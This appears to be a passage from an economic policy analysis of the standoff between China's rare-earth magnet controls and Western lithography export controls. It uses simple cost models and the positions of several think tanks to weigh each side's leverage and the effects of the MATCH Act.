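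Frankel's account explains less about which measures Washington gave up. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule ten days after Trump and Xi met in Busan but kept its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese negotiators had also asked it to ease. A president who simply wanted a deal could have traded both. More likely, Trump's preferences made Washington willing to bargain, and China's rare-earth controls largely determined what it gave up.

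Lobbying explains other cases better than Chinese pressure does. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to remove a chip-export measure from the defence bill. The concessions in the MATCH Act responded to complaints from toolmakers and allies, and no evidence links them to MOFCOM's warning in April. The bills had stalled for more than a year until a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 united lawmakers behind them, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). China's threats mainly influence the president, who negotiates the truce and takes the blame when factories close. Members of Congress bear less of that risk, which helps to explain why the largest new measure came from them.

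### A simple model of the two threats

The harm that a cut-off does depends on how much the target loses each month, how long its stocks last and how soon it can find a substitute:

target's loss = monthly loss × (months until a substitute − months of stocks)

sender's cost = monthly lost sales × months until a substitute

The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose a worldwide cut-off of Chinese magnets costs buyers $12 billion a month, about 2% of the monthly output that the IEA considered exposed to the October 2025 controls. Suppose also that stocks last two months and that factories outside China need three years to replace the supply. China would lose sales of about 4,800 tonnes a month, worth $0.3 billion at roughly $60 a kilogram.

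Suppose a ban on immersion machines costs China $3 billion a month once its stockpile runs out, that the stockpile lasts three years, and that Chinese machines take seven years to replace ASML's. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik* (2026) cites a Bernstein analyst's estimate that such a ban puts 16% of ASML's revenue at risk. ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so it would lose about $0.7 billion a month. A ban on servicing would start to hurt after about six months, the usual interval between major maintenance visits. Suppose it then costs ASML $0.2 billion a month, and China $2 billion a month until Chinese engineers can take over three years later.

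| Cut-off | Target's loss in the first six months | Target's loss until a substitute arrives | Sender's lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets, with two months of stocks | $48 billion | $408 billion | $11 billion |
| Magnets, with a year of stocks | Nothing | $288 billion | $11 billion |
| New immersion machines | Nothing | $144 billion | $59 billion |
| Servicing of existing machines | Nothing | $60 billion | $7 billion |

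The monthly losses for chips are guesses. To match the magnet total of $408 billion, a ban on new machines would have to cost China $8.5 billion a month. The first column is more reliable because it depends mostly on inventories. Losing magnets would do damage almost at once, while both lithography threats would take at least half a year to do any. A government worried about the next election or summit will therefore fear losing magnets more. The table omits EUV because China already bears that loss.

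A ban would probably cost ASML less than the table suggests. *ASML Aktie* (2026) notes that ASML might sell the freed delivery slots to other customers, because its machines are scarce. If it recovered three-quarters of the lost sales, the cost would fall from $59 billion to $15 billion. A lower cost would make a Western threat to stop sales more credible, but Western governments would also rely less on the truce to protect ASML.

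A government planning a new control must also guess how likely retaliation is. It should hold back if

chance of a cut-off × loss from the cut-off > value of the new control

Suppose Washington values a control at $20 billion and looks six months ahead. With two months of magnet stocks, a cut-off would cost $48 billion over that period, so Washington should hold back if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 42% (20 / 48). Officials who had just watched China announce the October 2025 controls could easily have put the chance that high. Those who issued the remote-access rule a year later, with the truce newly extended, could reasonably have put it lower. With a year of stocks, a cut-off would cause no loss within six months, so Washington would have no reason to hold back, however likely a cut-off was.

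### Why using a chokepoint speeds up its replacement

A second magnet cut-off would do less harm than the first. If the first led buyers to hold six months of stocks and brought new factories forward by a year, the loss from the second would be 12 × (24 − 6) = $216 billion, about half as much.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models this process. A dominant country threatens to cut off trade or finance unless others do as it wants. Economies of scale make a dominant supplier cheap and the alternatives worse, which increases its power. Other countries anticipate the threats and pay to reduce their dependence, so a chokepoint can erode even if nobody uses it. Using it gives buyers a much better reason to believe the threat. A dominant supplier would gain by convincing others that it will not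 abuse its position, but each new control makes that promise harder to believe.

Their paper also finds that power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches control of the whole market. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. Suppose a manufacturer combines inputs from several suppliers, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily it switches between them. If it loses a supplier that accounted for a given share of its spending, its input costs change by

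cost after / cost before = (1 − share)^(−1/(σ − 1))

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 3, losing a supplier with a 94% share, which is China's share of sintered magnet production, multiplies the cost by 4.1. The multiple is 2.2 for an 80% share and 1.6 for a 60% share. Cutting the share from 94% to 80% reduces the damage far more than cutting it from 80% to 60%, so governments can remove much of China's leverage without matching its output. A chipmaker that needs EUV machines depends on a supplier with a share of roughly 100%, and at 100% the formula gives no finite cost.

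The theory also implies that countries acting separately spend too much on duplicate supply. The Rhodium Group sees that risk among the West's allies, who cooperate fairly well on mines but compete with one another in cars, machinery and electronics. The model fits the chip contest less well, because its core case has one dominant country making threats, whereas China and the West threaten each other. Several governments also control the Western chokepoint, and they disagree about how to use it.

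### The dispute over what to do next

Camba compares the two chokepoints by how long they last, how hard they are to replace, how precisely they work, how use affects them and how well their owners can sustain them. He puts the West ahead on all five. His strongest point concerns the effect of use. Worldwide sales pay for the next generation of chips, so a Chinese firm that catches up with one generation still trails the next. Dysprosium doesn't advance in this way, and a good oxide from Malaysia can replace a Chinese one. This makes the Western chokepoint better for denial, but not a better deterrent over a few months, when stocks matter more than technology. Camba's forecast also depends on allies staying aligned, and the quarrel over the MATCH Act shows how easily they could diverge.

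Carnegie Endowment researchers fault Washington for announcing its intentions early and then applying its controls piecemeal. They also expect China's leverage to fade with use. The Rhodium Group makes the best case against that expectation, finding that Beijing is extending its controls from raw materials to manufactured goods and to sales between foreign companies. China still has too few qualified officials abroad to check who uses its exports, though it is working to fix that. The decrees that expose firms to risk when they look for other suppliers could also slow diversification. One control may lose its force while China adds others, as it did with robots in November.

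CSIS wants Washington to stop bargaining over its export controls, because the deals of 2025 made it acceptable for China to do the same. It proposes talks with Beijing on common standards for listing goods and companies, checking end users and applying rules abroad. Amuse on X, a pseudonymous newsletter sympathetic to Trump, argues that the president needs to be free to bargain over controls and that the MATCH Act would prevent this. CSIS's argument suits a ban on selling new machines, which works best if no deal can undo it. Amuse's suits the threat to stop servicing machines, which requires someone who can promise that servicing will continue. The December compromise leaves room for such a promise, but the promise's value depends on how readily American officials grant the licences.

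CNAS argues for tighter controls. It says that controlling the machines matters more than controlling any particular chip, and that Dutch equipment could indirectly help Russia because China works with Russia on military AI. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replied in October that the proposed restrictions would speed up China's own toolmakers. In support, the Hindustan Times article cites a Bernstein estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of chip-equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The rise is weak evidence against a ban, because it happened while ASML was selling China record numbers of machines and the state was subsidising local ones.

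Other arguments against a ban are stronger. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new machines. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the article warned that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. ASML has about €9 billion of annual sales at stake, but any shortage of ordinary chips would hurt Western buyers too.

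Beijing maintains that its controls are defensive and target no particular country, and that American restrictions are the real source of risk for companies. The order of events partly supports this account, since China's gallium licences, its rare-earth rules of April and October 2025 and its countermeasures of August 2026 all followed American or allied measures. The curbs on Japan are an exception, because they followed the Japanese prime minister's comments about Taiwan.
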